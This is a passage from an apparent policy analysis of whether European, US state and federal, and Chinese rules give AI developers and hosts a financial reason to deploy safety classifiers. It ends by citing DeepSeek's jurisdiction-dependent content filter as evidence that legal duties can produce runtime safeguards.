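Suppose a large developer has $2 billion in revenue and spends $1 billion a year on serving its models. In the earlier example, a classifier cost such a company $239 million a year at a 23.7% overhead and $12 million at 1%. The maximum European fine would be $60 million. At the 23.7% overhead, paying that fine every year would have been cheaper than running the classifier. At 1%, the classifier pays for itself if it lowers the yearly chance of the maximum fine by 20 percentage points. The drop in overhead therefore made the European rules a much stronger reason to deploy a classifier.

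The state fines are too small to have the same effect. From 2028, a first violation in all three states could cost a company up to $3 million in total, a quarter of the price of the cheaper classifier. A prosecutor might count one failure as many violations, and the bad publicity could cost more than the fine. Still, these laws do more to make companies open about their safeguards than to make safeguards profitable.

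A federal withdrawal could be as expensive as the European fine. If half of the company's revenue came from one model, and customers didn't switch to an older one, losing it for 19 days would cost about $52 million. The company would also risk losing those customers permanently. It would therefore have a strong incentive to satisfy the government, but that would encourage better classifiers only if the government cared about them.

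The American and European laws barely affect small developers. A company with $1 million in serving costs is far below the states' revenue threshold, and its models probably took much less than 10²⁵ operations to train. Its only legal reason to pay the fixed cost of a safeguard against weapons or cyberattacks is the possibility of a lawsuit. A small company in China has more reason to install a filter, because the Chinese standard applies to companies of any size.

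Hosts gain even less from a safeguard under Western rules. The state laws define a developer as someone who has trained a model or started to, so they don't cover a company that only runs other people's models. In Europe, a host that runs a model without changing it isn't the model's provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The federal review apparently leaves out the models that most independent hosts run. The Chinese standard, by contrast, applies to any organisation that offers generative AI to the public through a website or an API, whoever trained the model.

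### Signs of changed practice

It is too early to expect much evidence from New York or Illinois. California's law mostly codified what companies were already doing, and its findings describe frameworks as an established practice among the major developers. Meta published a new framework in April 2026, after the law took effect, but had published an earlier one before the law existed.

Europe's rules may have influenced when Google and xAI announced their weapons safeguards more than what they built. Both companies announced safeguards in August 2025. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August, a year before the AI Office could enforce them. But Anthropic and OpenAI had acted earlier, and all four companies cited their models' abilities, not the law.

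China provides the best evidence that a legal duty can produce a runtime safeguard. Chinese rules already required companies to control politically sensitive content when *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works*, a January 2025 Wired article, compared copies of DeepSeek's R1 model running in DeepSeek's own app, on the American host Together AI and on the magazine's own computer. The app blocked answers on politically sensitive subjects, sometimes after it had begun to show them. The copy on Together AI, which had no such legal duty, and the one on the magazine's computer lacked this filter, although the model's training still slanted some of their answers. DeepSeek had evidently paid for a filter where Chinese law gave it a reason to.
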